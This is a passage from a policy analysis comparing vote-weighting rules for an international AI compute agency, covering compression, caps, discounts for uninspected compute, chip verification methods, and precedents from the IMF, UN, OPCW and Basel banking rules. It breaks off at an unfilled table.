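Compression reduces the largest shares without setting a ceiling. The simplest version gives each state votes in proportion to the square root of its compute. In the four-state example, the square roots add up to 18.33, and each state's vote share is its own root divided by that total.

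| State | Units of compute | Square root | Vote share | Gain from one more unit (points) | Gain without compression (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 7.75 | 42.3% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 20 | 4.47 | 24.4% | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| C | 15 | 3.87 | 21.1% | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| D | 5 | 2.24 | 12.2% | 1.07 | 0.95 |

If *x* is a state's compute, *v* its vote share and *k* the exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root, the marginal vote gain is

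*k* × *v* × (1 − *v*) / *x*

For A this is 0.5 × 0.423 × 0.577 / 60, or about 0.20 points. For D it is 0.5 × 0.122 × 0.878 / 5, or 1.07 points. Compression halves A's reward but slightly raises D's, because the square root rises fastest when compute is low. D's reward is higher only for small additions, though. If D adds 5 units, it gains 4.2 points in total, less than the 4.5 it would gain without compression.

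The reward for entering is much larger. If E joins with no compute and then installs one unit, it receives 5.2% of the votes, more than five times what the unit would earn without compression. If a unit costs $10 billion, E could spend $1 billion on a tenth of a unit and receive 1.7%. A drafter could reduce this reward by counting each state's first 5 units in direct proportion and applying the square root only above that. E's first unit would then earn 2.4%, still more than double the uncompressed figure.

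Compression also rewards splitting compute among allies. If A spread its 60 units equally over itself and three new allies, the four together would have 59% of the votes, nearly the 60% that the square root was meant to reduce. Voting power would also still change in steps. By coincidence, A and B together hold exactly two-thirds of the votes in the table, so one more unit in C or D would stop them from passing major decisions alone.

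The IMF compresses quotas much less, with an exponent of 0.95. The same exponent would reduce A's vote share only from 60% to 58.3% and raise D's from 5% to 5.5%. Another unit of compute would then add 0.38 percentage points to A's share and 0.99 to D's. Even this small adjustment divided the IMF's directors, who agreed to keep it for twenty years and then review it, and an exponent of 0.5 would cut the largest members' shares much further.

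### Votes that ignore compute

As the exponent falls towards zero, differences in compute affect votes less, and at zero every state with any compute has the same number of votes. Equal votes remove both the reward for building compute and A's protection against limits on its chips. A threshold above 75% would restore that protection, but it would give D the same blocking power with a twelfth of A's compute.

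Weighting votes by population would give a voice to countries that have few chips but would still suffer if AI went wrong. But the United States would get only about 4% of the votes, and if decisions required 85% of the votes, India and China would each have a veto. It would be very hard to get the United States to join on those terms.

GDP is a better compromise. A formula based on it alone would have given the United States a calculated IMF share of 20.9%, enough for a veto under an 85% rule. Building data centres would raise a state's share only slightly. The world's output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so spending $10 billion on another unit would add at most 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.95 for D under compute-weighted voting. But GDP doesn't measure how much a limit on chips would hurt each state. A rich country with no AI industry would have a large say over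 data centres it doesn't own, while a small country that hosts many would have hardly any.

Drafters can also divide some votes equally and the rest by compute. If half are divided each way, A has 42.5%, B 22.5%, C 20% and D 15%, close to their shares under the square-root rule. But each state gains half as much from another unit of compute as it would under compute-weighted voting, so D gains 0.48 points instead of the 1.07 it would gain under the square-root rule. A drafter who wants smaller differences between states' votes, without extra rewards for small builders, should prefer this mixture to compression.

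The treaty should state the equal part as a percentage of all votes. The IMF originally gave each member 250 basic votes, whose share of the total shrank as quotas grew. The 2008 reform fixed basic votes at 5.502% of the total and made the adjustment automatic, so nobody at the Fund could block it. With compute-weighted voting, the share of a fixed number of equal votes would shrink much faster. If 100 equal votes made up half the total at the start and compute tripled every year, the equal votes would make up a quarter after one year and a tenth after two.

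Equal votes also attract new members who bring little compute. E would receive 10% of the votes just for joining, no matter whose interests it served. The double majority does not protect against this, because it also counts states.

### Matching the rule to the worry

The table compares these rules in the four-state example, with gains in percentage points of the vote. The last column shows what a fifth member gains from its first unit of compute, beyond any votes it receives for joining.

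| Rule | A's votes | D's votes | A's gain per unit | D's gain per unit | Newcomer's gain from first unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-weighted, current figures | 60% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Compute on a past date | 60% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% cap, rest shared in proportion | 40% | 7.5% | 0 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| 40% cap, surplus shared equally | 40% | 11.7% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Square root | 42.3% | 12.2% | 0.20 | 1.07 | 5.17 |
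| Half equal votes, half by compute | 42.5% | 15% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| One vote per state | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cap is the best way to discourage the largest holder, A, from building more, because it removes A's reward entirely, while the square root only halves it. The surplus above the cap should go to the other members equally, so that the cap doesn't encourage them to build instead. But A's reward was the smallest to begin with, so the stronger reason for a cap is that it stops A from deciding everything alone.

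If newcomers are racing to build compute, the best remedy is to count compute as of a past date. Compression would make the race worse, and so would a cap with proportional sharing. If members won't accept frozen votes, the half-and-half mixture is the next best choice, provided the agency controls who joins.

Both worries are serious for an agency that limits the stock of compute, so its treaty could apply an equally shared 40% cap to figures from a past date. A, B, C and D would then have 40%, 26.7%, 21.7% and 11.7% of the votes, and none of them could gain votes by building compute. With a two-thirds threshold, A could block a decision alone but would need at least one other state to pass one. For an agency that only sets testing standards, extra chips are a smaller risk and votes that no longer match who runs AI are a larger one, so it could recalculate votes every year under the mixture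 or the equally shared cap.

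## Discount compute that is outside safeguards

Counting dates, caps and compression treat every chip alike, whether or not the agency can see what it does. A treaty could instead give more votes for safeguarded compute, meaning compute that a state declares to the agency and opens to checks on its use. Each state's votes would be proportional to its counted compute:

S + d × U

S is the state's safeguarded compute, U is the rest, and d is a number between 0 and 1 that the treaty sets. If d is 1, the rule is ordinary compute-weighted voting. If d is 0, only safeguarded compute earns votes.

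Suppose d is 0.25. A has opened half of its 60 units to checks, B and D have opened all of theirs, and C has opened none. The table shows the resulting votes and how they would change if C either opened its 15 units or built 15 more outside safeguards.

| State | Safeguarded units | Other units | Counted units | Vote share | Share if C opens its 15 units | Share if C builds 15 more outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
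| A | 30 | 30 | 37.5 | 56.6% | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30.2% | 25.8% | 28.6% |
| C | 0 | 15 | 3.75 | 5.7% | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.1% |

Building more compute would nearly double C's vote share and cost $150 billion, if a unit costs $10 billion. C would more than triple its share by opening its existing data centres, and the only drawbacks would be inspections and lost secrecy.

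Whenever one state opens its compute to safeguards, the others lose vote share. If C does so, A's share drops below half, and A loses sole control under a simple majority. B's share falls by more than four percentage points, although all its compute was open from the start. Both therefore have a reason to find fault with C's safeguards.

### Openness without restraint

With d at 0.25, each existing unit that C places under safeguards adds 0.75 to its counted compute, and each new unit outside safeguards adds 0.25. But each new unit under safeguards adds 1. If C kept its 15 old units outside safeguards and built 15 new ones under safeguards, it would have 23.1% of the votes, more than it would get by only placing the old ones under safeguards.

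The discount increases the reward for building safeguarded compute as long as some compute stays outside safeguards. The marginal vote gain from a safeguarded unit is (1 − s)/Q, where Q is the total counted compute rather than the world total. In the example, Q is 66.25 instead of 100, so D's gain per unit rises from 0.95 points to 1.40, and an implied subsidy of 2.4% becomes 3.5%. Once every state has placed all its compute under safeguards, Q returns to 100 and D's gain to 0.95, the same as with no discount.

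The rule therefore rewards states for opening their compute to inspection, but not for building less of it. An agency that limits training runs may accept this because inspecting chips matters more to its work than reducing their number, although a state that left the treaty could still switch inspected chips to forbidden work. An agency that limits the total stock of compute needs more than this rule.

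It could combine the discount with a past counting date. The agency would start from a state's compute on that date and subtract (1 − d) for every unit the state now keeps outside safeguards, up to its original total. C could still raise its counted compute from 3.75 units to 15 by opening its data centres, but building new ones would add nothing. If A built 10 more units outside safeguards, its counted compute would fall from 37.5 to 30.

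This version works best while a ceiling keeps the stock steady. If compute tripled every year and A kept half of it closed, A would have 90 closed units after one year. The subtraction would then reach its limit, leaving A with only 15 counted units even though it was no more secretive than before.

### Military and secret sites

A lower d gives C a stronger reason to open up, but A also loses more votes for any compute it keeps closed. The table shows this trade-off when A keeps half its compute closed.

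| d | A's votes if C stays closed | A's votes if C opens | C's gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 58.1% | 52.9% | 8.0 points |
| 0.25 | 56.6% | 48.4% | 13.7 points |
| 0 | 54.5% | 42.9% | 21.4 points |

If C opens, A keeps its majority only if d is more than a third. A might respond by opening more of its own sites, which is the purpose of the rule. But A may use some of those sites for military or intelligence work that it wouldn't show to foreign inspectors for any number of votes. The discount would then reduce A's votes without getting those sites opened. As d approaches zero, half of A's chips add almost nothing to its votes, while any limit the agency sets could still apply to all of its chips. A would then have much less reason to join.

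The discount could also give China a veto. Under an 85% rule, China's 14% of the world's compute falls just short of one. Suppose votes follow location and every country except the United States opens all its compute. With d at 0.25, China's share would pass 15% if the United States kept about 12% of its own compute closed. With d at zero, 9% would be enough. The American government would have to weigh each secret data centre against the chance of giving China a veto.

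The MIRI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It would have inspectors continuously verify how states use the chips in their declared clusters. If the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance about some chips, the state must power them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. But the technical body can use different methods at sites that matter to national security. Under such a treaty there would be little lawful closed compute to discount, so the discount suits an agency whose members won't accept inspections everywhere.

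A drafter could borrow the idea of different methods and let a military data centre earn full votes by accepting measurements from outside the building, such as its power draw, heat and network traffic. Inspectors would learn something about what the chips are doing, though less than they would from access to the machines. The treaty could instead let each state keep a tenth of its compute closed to inspectors without losing votes, but that would exempt 6 units for A and only half a unit for D.

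### What "safeguarded" could mean

A treaty needs a test for safeguarded compute that inspectors can apply to a particular data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) offers a starting point by dividing verification into smaller goals. Inspectors should be able to confirm that a state has described its declared workloads accurately, that its known clusters aren't running major undeclared workloads, and that it hasn't assembled large undeclared clusters elsewhere. The treaty can use the first two goals to define safeguarded compute, but not the third, because inspecting one data centre can't show whether the state has hidden others.

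The simplest safeguards keep track of the chips. Under joint monitoring, inspectors and the operator would watch everything that enters or leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, since existing fences and cameras are probably good enough. But inspectors would more likely install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips, to make sure nobody removes, adds or modifies any.

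Checking what the chips do takes more equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices, vetted by both sides, that record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster. Inspectors would compare the sample with the traffic the declared work should produce. Separate sensors would measure power draw, so if one system failed or was tricked, the other might still reveal it.

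Such checks can expose commercial and strategic secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends research on methods that protect privacy. Such methods would also make the voting rule work better, because C would give up less by opening its data centres.

Inspectors need to at least count closed compute. If they never enter C's data centres, C could claim 25 closed units instead of 15, raising its vote share from 5.7% to 9.1% without adding any chips. The treaty should therefore give the weight of d only to chips that inspectors have counted, for instance on delivery, and no votes to the rest. Compute would then have a weight of 0 if nobody had counted it, 0.25 if inspectors had counted it but couldn't check its use, and 1 if they had counted it and could check its use.

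### What inspectors can verify in 2026

Under a rule that assigns votes to the host country, inspectors must first establish where each chip is. They can roughly locate a chip by having it answer a coded signal from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates software for this as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new research.

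CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious. It finds that such signals, backed by physical inspections, are the best available method and that the cost is manageable, but warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked. American politicians and companies are still arguing about whether to require these checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a congressman who co-sponsors a chip-tracking bill says Nvidia privately told him tracking was feasible, while the industry association to which Nvidia belongs called it "potentially infeasible".

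Some chip tracking has begun. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool covers over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, a tiny part of the world's stock. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

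Public records identify the owners of AI chips more often than their locations. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), researchers using these records have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but have identified the buildings that hold only 15%. The researchers looked only for large sites, so a treaty's inspectors should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even then, perhaps a million chips would be unaccounted for, about 5% of the total and as much as D holds in the four-state example. Hidden compute is harder to find at smaller sites, and if inspectors can't find it, the agency monitors only the compute "that actors choose to show".

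Votes depend on installed chips, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. To check a limit on training, inspectors still need to know how hard the chips are working. Cloud companies already record the hours they bill for each chip, and buildings have electricity meters. Ansari considers both usable now for rough estimates, but says meters built into the chips to count their calculations still need research. Chip firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop them, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread, so a treaty could not rely on them for at least five and a half years.

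Progress has been fastest in identifying what chips are used for. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power readings falsely indicate training. By September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) had put a probe on the power supply of an Nvidia H200, as described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from running a finished model, and both from non-AI work, with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The result comes from a single chip, the method needs physical access, and deliberately disguising training can make it harder to recognise.

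A month later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden among declared work of another kind, provided the chips train in step with one another. Neither result would let inspectors determine what a model learned or how dangerous it is. They would need something like a proof of training, in which a developer saves snapshots of a model as it trains and an inspector repeats parts of the run to check the results against the snapshots. Ansari lists this among the methods that still need research.

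Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. But inspectors, cameras, chip registers and power meters would already support a useful definition of safeguarded compute. Ansari would require only that tampering with the hardware leave evidence, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, because no device can be made tamper-proof against a determined state. The treaty could let its technical body add newer methods as they mature, as long as states have time to install them before the change affects their votes.

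### Charging less for safer compute

The permits that Christoph proposes for high-stakes training runs also give compute different weights. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier on the number of permits it needs. To use 10 units of compute, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 8 permits, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need 15. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating cost more than complying.

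A safe developer still pays for every unit it uses under this scheme, so it has a reason both to be safer and to use less. The voting rule instead gives a state with perfect safeguards votes for every unit it has, so the state has a reason to be more open and to build more. Weights that work well in a charge may therefore not work as well in a reward.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes another weighting, meant to estimate how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the compute used to train a model by scores between 0 and 1 for the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems. Above a certain level of capability, the score for reach can't fall to zero, so even an isolated frontier model still counts as a risk. The voting rule also needs a minimum, but its purpose is to keep A in the treaty. Setting d above zero ensures that closed compute always carries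 some weight.

### What banks did with risk weights

Both proposals are modelled on banking, where regulators have weighted assets by risk for decades. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take losses before depositors do. If the requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, a €100 million loan with a 100% weight needs €8 million of capital, and the same loan with a 50% weight needs €4 million. Banks usually want to hold less capital, so they gain from low weights.

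The first international rules, Basel I, sorted assets into a few broad classes. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. Supervisors had to approve every model. The largest banks adopted this approach, while smaller ones kept the standard weights.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the models against German loan records. Banks switched their loan portfolios to the new system one at a time, so a firm might have loans from two banks when only one of the loans was under the new system. Both banks had to estimate the firm's chance of defaulting within a year, but the estimate determined how much capital the loan needed at only one of them, because the other bank's portfolio was still waiting for approval. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29%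 lower where they determined capital.

The banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital across all the loans under the new system if the rules had used actual default rates. The banks seem to have known these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. They understated risk most where they had the most to gain, for example when they were short of capital, and where the rules left them more discretion.

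Estimates for existing loans didn't drop suddenly when the loans moved to the new system. Underestimation was worse in loans that banks made after the reform, which suggests that the models became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them. Behn and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, and they don't weigh the damage against benefits such as extra lending. But the evidence is strong that banks' own estimates were too low, and supervisors' approval didn't prevent this.

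A state that classified its own data centres would face the same temptation. If A reported 40 safeguarded units when it had 30, its vote share would rise from 56.6% to 61.0%, higher than it would be without any discount. States would have less room than banks to misreport, because it is easier to check whether a camera is running than how likely a firm is to default. They would have more room if the treaty weighted each site by an estimate of its danger.

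This favours a few simple weights over a finely graded scale. Behn and colleagues cite the economists Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that crude rules can work better than sophisticated ones when enforcement is difficult. A single d is crude, since it treats a closed university laboratory like a closed military site, but it leaves little to argue about. Christoph knows that banks game capital rules and still thinks imperfect prices are better than none. The German evidence is compatible with that view, provided the evaluators don't work for the companies or states they assess.

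### Who should set the weights

The members shouldn't be able to change d by an ordinary vote. If a simple majority were enough, A could use its 56.6% of the votes to raise d to 1 and return its share to 60%. It would have a strong reason to do so before C opened its data centres and A lost its majority. The treaty should set the value of d and make it as hard to amend as a past counting date.

Inspectors employed by the agency should then decide which compute meets the definition, using criteria published in advance. CSET recommends a similar separation for location checks, with a certified third party running the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A deadline would stop A and B from delaying C's approval. For example, C's compute could count in full 90 days after C gave inspectors full access, unless they had reported a specific fault.

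The agency should also pay for the inspections. Only the largest German banks could afford the systems that Basel II's models required, and they expanded their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard weights. Safeguards also have fixed costs, so if each state paid for its own, D would pay more per unit than A. D might then leave its 5 units closed and lose most of its votes simply because it was small.

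## Tie votes to verified compliance or restraint

Counting compute outside safeguards at a discount rewards a state for letting inspectors in, whatever they find. A treaty could also make votes depend on how states behave. It could suspend the votes of a state that breaks the rules, multiply each state's votes by a compliance score, or give the most votes to the states that build the least compute.

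Suspension and scores reduce the reward for building only if building is against the rules. If the four-state agency gives each state a quota for its stock of compute, D can lose votes for building beyond its quota. But if the agency limits only training runs, D can add a unit of compute without breaking any rule and gain 0.94 percentage points of the vote.

### Suspending a state's votes

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its unpaid dues equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years. Nobody has to propose or approve the suspension. A UN spokesman quoted by China Daily (2026) said it wasn't the Secretary-General's decision, because the rule is in the Charter. The Assembly can still let the state vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control, as it did for Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe in 2025, according to the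 United Nations.

Suspensions under Article 19 are routine. Iran was among seven states that lost their votes in January 2021 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Seven UN Members Lose Right to Vote over Unpaid Dues*). Venezuela and eight others had lost theirs by February 2026 (Report.az, *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In one earlier year the number reached 45 (UN Watch, *Forty-five countries lose their right to vote at the General Assembly*). Losing the vote doesn't reliably make a state pay. ISHR, a human rights organisation, reports that Venezuela owed the equivalent of nearly 16 years of dues.

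The threat may have worked better on the United States, which paid nothing in 2025. In May 2026 the UN put the country's debt at more than $4 billion, and in August a former UN official told Reuters that it would probably lose its vote in January without further payments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman then said the country no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, according to the Thai news report *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (RYT9, 2026). It still owed $4.26 billion at the end of that month, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The US government didn't explain the payment, so the link to the vote is likely but unconfirmed.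 If the vote was the reason, the United States paid just enough to keep it, much as the clinker plants produced just enough to keep their permits.

The IMF can also suspend votes, but only in stages and only if members with 70% of the votes agree. It has suspended the votes of only a handful of members. Zimbabwe fell behind on its debts to the Fund in February 2001. The Fund cut off Zimbabwe's loans, then its technical assistance, and then suspended its votes in 2003, when the country owed $233 million, according to the IMF (2003).

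Zimbabwe's voting rights at the Fund evidently didn't depend on its debts alone. In March 2006 the Fund's board refused to restore them, although Zimbabwe had cleared its arrears to the Fund's main account, according to Central Banking's *IMF upholds sanctions against Zimbabwe*. The Fund's staff had recommended restoring them, according to GlobalCapital's *Zimbabwe “cheated” by Fund on voting rights*. Zimbabwe's finance minister blamed the United States, saying that restoration needed 85% of the votes and that the United States held about 17%. The Fund's articles require only 70%, so the United States would have needed allies to block restoration. Members restored the rights in February 2010 to recognise a new government's progress, when Zimbabwe still had to clear $1.3 billion of arrears before it could borrow, according to The Star's *IMF restores Zimbabwe's voting rights after 7 years*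 (2010).

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a violation. They have done this once, in April 2021, when they took away Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that this was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to SpaceWar.

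The suspension was to last until the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had completed a list of measures. In November 2025, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, members let the Executive Council decide instead, "taking into account any progress made". Their decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), says that it sets no precedent. The council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, according to DW.

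Losing its vote doesn't seem to have changed the Assad government's behaviour. A council decision, OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government, including more than three years after the suspension. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, and one vote among 193 mattered little to a government fighting for survival.

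In the four-state agency, the threat of suspension would affect members unequally. Under a simple majority, D's 5% can't change the outcome of a vote, so D would lose no power if suspended. A would lose sole control, and B would then hold half of the remaining votes. But B, C and D would all gain power from A's suspension, so A would have little reason to trust their judgement of its conduct. If A left the agency, it would also take 60% of the compute with it.

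Suspension is therefore most workable when it follows from a fact inspectors can record, such as a state keeping them out of a declared data centre for 30 days. The treaty should say which votes the state loses. In January 2023 Gabon lost its vote in the General Assembly but kept its vote on the Security Council, where it was then a member, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues*. The treaty should also require a suspended state to keep observing the treaty's limits and accepting inspections, as the decision on Syria did.

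### A penalty that Congress never applied

A rule that takes away votes automatically depends on someone collecting the figures. The Fourteenth Amendment, which replaced the three-fifths rule after the American Civil War, shows what can happen when nobody does. Once slavery ended, southern states could count every formerly enslaved person in full and gain seats in Congress, even if none of them were allowed to vote. According to the Heritage Foundation, there was too little support in 1866 for giving Black men the vote directly, so the drafters chose to penalise states that denied it.

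Section 2 of the amendment, which MacNeill (2021) reproduces, cuts a state's representation in proportion to the share of its adult male citizens who are denied the vote. The reduced count is

N × (1 − x/M)

where N is the state's population, M is the number of male citizens aged 21 or over, and x is the number of them to whom it denies the vote for reasons other than rebellion or crime. Suppose a state has a million people, including 200,000 adult male citizens, and turns away 80,000 of these men. Its count falls by 40%, to 600,000. Each man it turns away costs it five people in the count.

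This severe penalty had no thresholds to exploit, yet Congress has never applied it, as *The Penalty Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment's Consistency on Universal Representation* notes. expanddem's *A Constitutional Provision We Ignored for 150 Years* gives one reason: when Congress tried to use the 1870 census to enforce the penalty, officials found it almost impossible to get reliable figures on how many men had been denied the vote. Northern enthusiasm for protecting Black voters then faded. Some politicians tried again after the 1920 election and in 1957, without success.

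The wording was also vague. A state incurs the penalty if it denies the vote or "in any way" abridges it. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, nobody has settled whether voter registration and identity-card laws count. An AI treaty that penalised states for failing to cooperate "fully" would invite the same disputes.

The amendment also left enforcement to Congress, where the states that stood to lose seats could vote on the penalty. As a southern state shut more Black men out of elections, its seats in Congress became more likely to go to politicians who opposed the penalty. Enforcement would have been more likely if an independent census office had been required to calculate and publish the reduction each decade, though the office would still have needed reliable figures.

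### Multiplying votes by a score

Section 2 was in effect a compliance score, since a state that denied the vote to 40% of its men would have kept 0.6 of its representation. A compute treaty could work the same way, with each state's votes proportional to

c × x

where x is its compute and c is a score between 0 and 1. If C scores 0.6 and the others score 1, C's 15 units count as 9. Its vote share falls from 15% to 9.6%, while A's rises from 60% to 63.8%.

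A state could make up for a low score by building more compute. With a score of 0.6, C would need 25 units instead of 15 to get its old share back, and the extra 10 would cost $100 billion at $10 billion a unit. To prevent this, the treaty can apply the score to the compute each state had on a past counting date.

The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries already uses scores to allocate much of its aid. Bank staff rate each country from 1 to 6 on 16 criteria, ranging from debt policy to the quality of public administration. They first agree on scores for a sample of countries, then use these as benchmarks for the rest. Governments can contest a score, but the Bank has the final say. The allocation formula adopted in 2017 cubes each country's overall rating. Before other adjustments, a country rated 4 therefore gets about 2.4 times as much aid as an otherwise identical country rated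 3, so even a half-point dispute can affect a large sum of money.

Many of these ratings depend on judgement, and two careful economists could easily disagree about the quality of a country's administration. The EU chose a narrower test when it revised its emissions trading rules in 2023. A plant that must have an energy audit loses 20% of its free permits if it doesn't carry out the auditor's recommendations. It keeps them if the recommended measure would take more than three years to pay for itself, if the cost is disproportionate, or if the plant has cut emissions equally by other means.

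Even this test relies partly on estimates. Suppose a new heat exchanger costs €1 million. If it saves €350,000 a year, it pays for itself in 2.9 years and the plant must install it. If the company can show that it saves only €320,000, the payback time is 3.1 years and the plant is exempt. German banks underestimated their borrowers' risks when low estimates reduced the capital they had to hold, and the company has a similar reason to underestimate savings.

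A compute treaty could mostly avoid estimates by scoring things that inspectors can count. Every state could start with a score of 1 and lose 0.05 for each declared site it failed to open on time, each large batch of chips it failed to declare and each training run it reported late. A state would recover the points when inspectors confirmed that it had fixed the fault. This score would measure compliance with the treaty but not how dangerous a state's AI projects were. A broader score would measure danger better, but states would have much more to argue about.

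### When members vote on their own scores

The World Bank's scores determine aid but not votes, so a low score doesn't weaken a country's position the next time scores are set. Scores in a compute treaty would determine votes, so if the members also voted on the scores, a majority could use one year's scores to increase its voting power in the next.

Suppose the four-state agency sets scores by simple majority each year, and the previous year's scores determine how many votes each state has. A starts with 60% of the votes, so it can give itself a score of 1 and everyone else 0.5. The others' 40 units then count as 20, and A has 75% of the votes. Without building any compute, A can halve their scores again the next year and reach 85.7%, enough to pass even decisions that need 85%.

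A two-thirds threshold gives less protection than it seems. A now needs a partner, and B might agree to halve the scores of C and D. The four states' units then count as 60, 20, 7.5 and 2.5, so A has 60 of 90, exactly two-thirds, and can mark B down alone the next year. B should foresee this and refuse, but if B is cautious enough to refuse every low score, the agency may be unable to punish real breaches. Nobody can ever mark A down, because the other three have only 40% between them.

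The treaty could bar a state from voting on its own score. B and C would then have 35 of the 40 votes on A's score and could cut it to 0.5. That would reduce A's vote share to 42.9% and end its sole control, so A would be unlikely to join on those terms. The ban also wouldn't stop states from trading good scores with each other.

Members could limit the damage by voting on scores with their original vote shares, so that one year's scores don't affect the next year's scoring. They could also set a minimum score. If the minimum is above 0.75, A stays below two-thirds of the vote even if it scores 1 and everyone else gets the minimum. At 0.8, for instance, the others' 40 units count as 32, and A has 65.2%.

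It would be better still for an independent assessor to make the decision instead of the members. The assessor, paid from a fixed levy and appointed for a single long term, could apply published tests, and its scores would take effect without a vote. A small panel of technical judges could hear appeals, but only on whether the assessor had applied the tests correctly. The IMF's staff could only make a recommendation about Zimbabwe's votes, which the board could set aside.

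Syria's case supports leaving members some discretion. The original test would have kept a cooperative new government suspended until it had completed every measure on a list drawn up for its predecessor. Newsday (2026) reports that the council restored Syria's vote to reward its engagement and its willingness to destroy stockpiles that the old government had hidden. A treaty can let members restore a state's votes early by a large majority but bar them from withholding votes once the assessor has certified that the state has fixed the breach. Under that rule, Syria could have regained its vote just as quickly, and Zimbabwe wouldn't have had to wait for the board once it had met the test set in advance.

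An assessor can't make A stay in the agency, so the other members may give in to A over a low score, as they might over a disputed count. They are more likely to uphold small deductions that A can quickly reverse than a full suspension.

### Rewarding states that hold back

Even with compliance scores, a state that follows the rules can still build compute to gain votes. Costello and Grainger propose a rule for emissions permits, which they call reverse grandfathering, that reverses this kind of incentive. Each firm gets permits worth a fixed sum minus a deduction for each unit of its past emissions, so a firm that emits less gets more.

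They also calculate how large the penalty should be. Let τ be the price of a permit in a well-designed market, which equals the harm that one more unit of emissions does to everyone else. Before the market exists, a firm ignores that harm. The rule makes the firm take it fully into account if

θ = −τ/(δω)

where δ discounts the future and ω is the probability that the market will arrive. In their simulated market for fishing rights, τ is $594 a tonne, δ is 0.9 and ω is 1, so θ is −$660. If captains saw only an even chance of a market, the penalty would have to be twice as large, and at one chance in ten it would have to be ten times as large.

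A penalty that strong leads the vessels it targets to opt out. A captain can ignore the rule, fish as before, and buy every permit when the market opens. With θ at −$660 and no fixed sum, all 4,898 vessels do better this way, so the rule has no effect. A fixed sum of $450,000 brings in about 60% of them. The most productive vessels still stay out, because they would have to give up the most fish and would get the fewest permits.

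Costello and Grainger therefore look for the best rule that costs the public nothing, and arrive at a penalty of $300 a tonne with a fixed sum of $809,000. Under their equations, an owner would reject this offer if the vessel would otherwise catch more than about 2,960 tonnes a year, three times the average. A vessel at that threshold would have to cut its catch to 2,430 tonnes, and its permits would be worth only $80,000, just enough to make up for the lost profit.

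In the simulation, this milder rule raises the fleet's profits by 16%, the fish stock by 19% and the catch by 4% compared with no regulation. Compared with opening the market at once, profits under reverse grandfathering are 14% lower and the stock is 25% smaller. About 81% of vessels prefer reverse grandfathering and the market that follows to no regulation. The 19% that lose are again the most productive, and Costello and Grainger warn that they may have enough political power to block the change.

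The table applies the same idea to votes. Each state starts with 37.5 votes and loses half a vote for every unit of compute it holds, which keeps the total at 100.

| State | Units of compute | Compute-weighted votes | Votes under the reverse rule | Change from one more unit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
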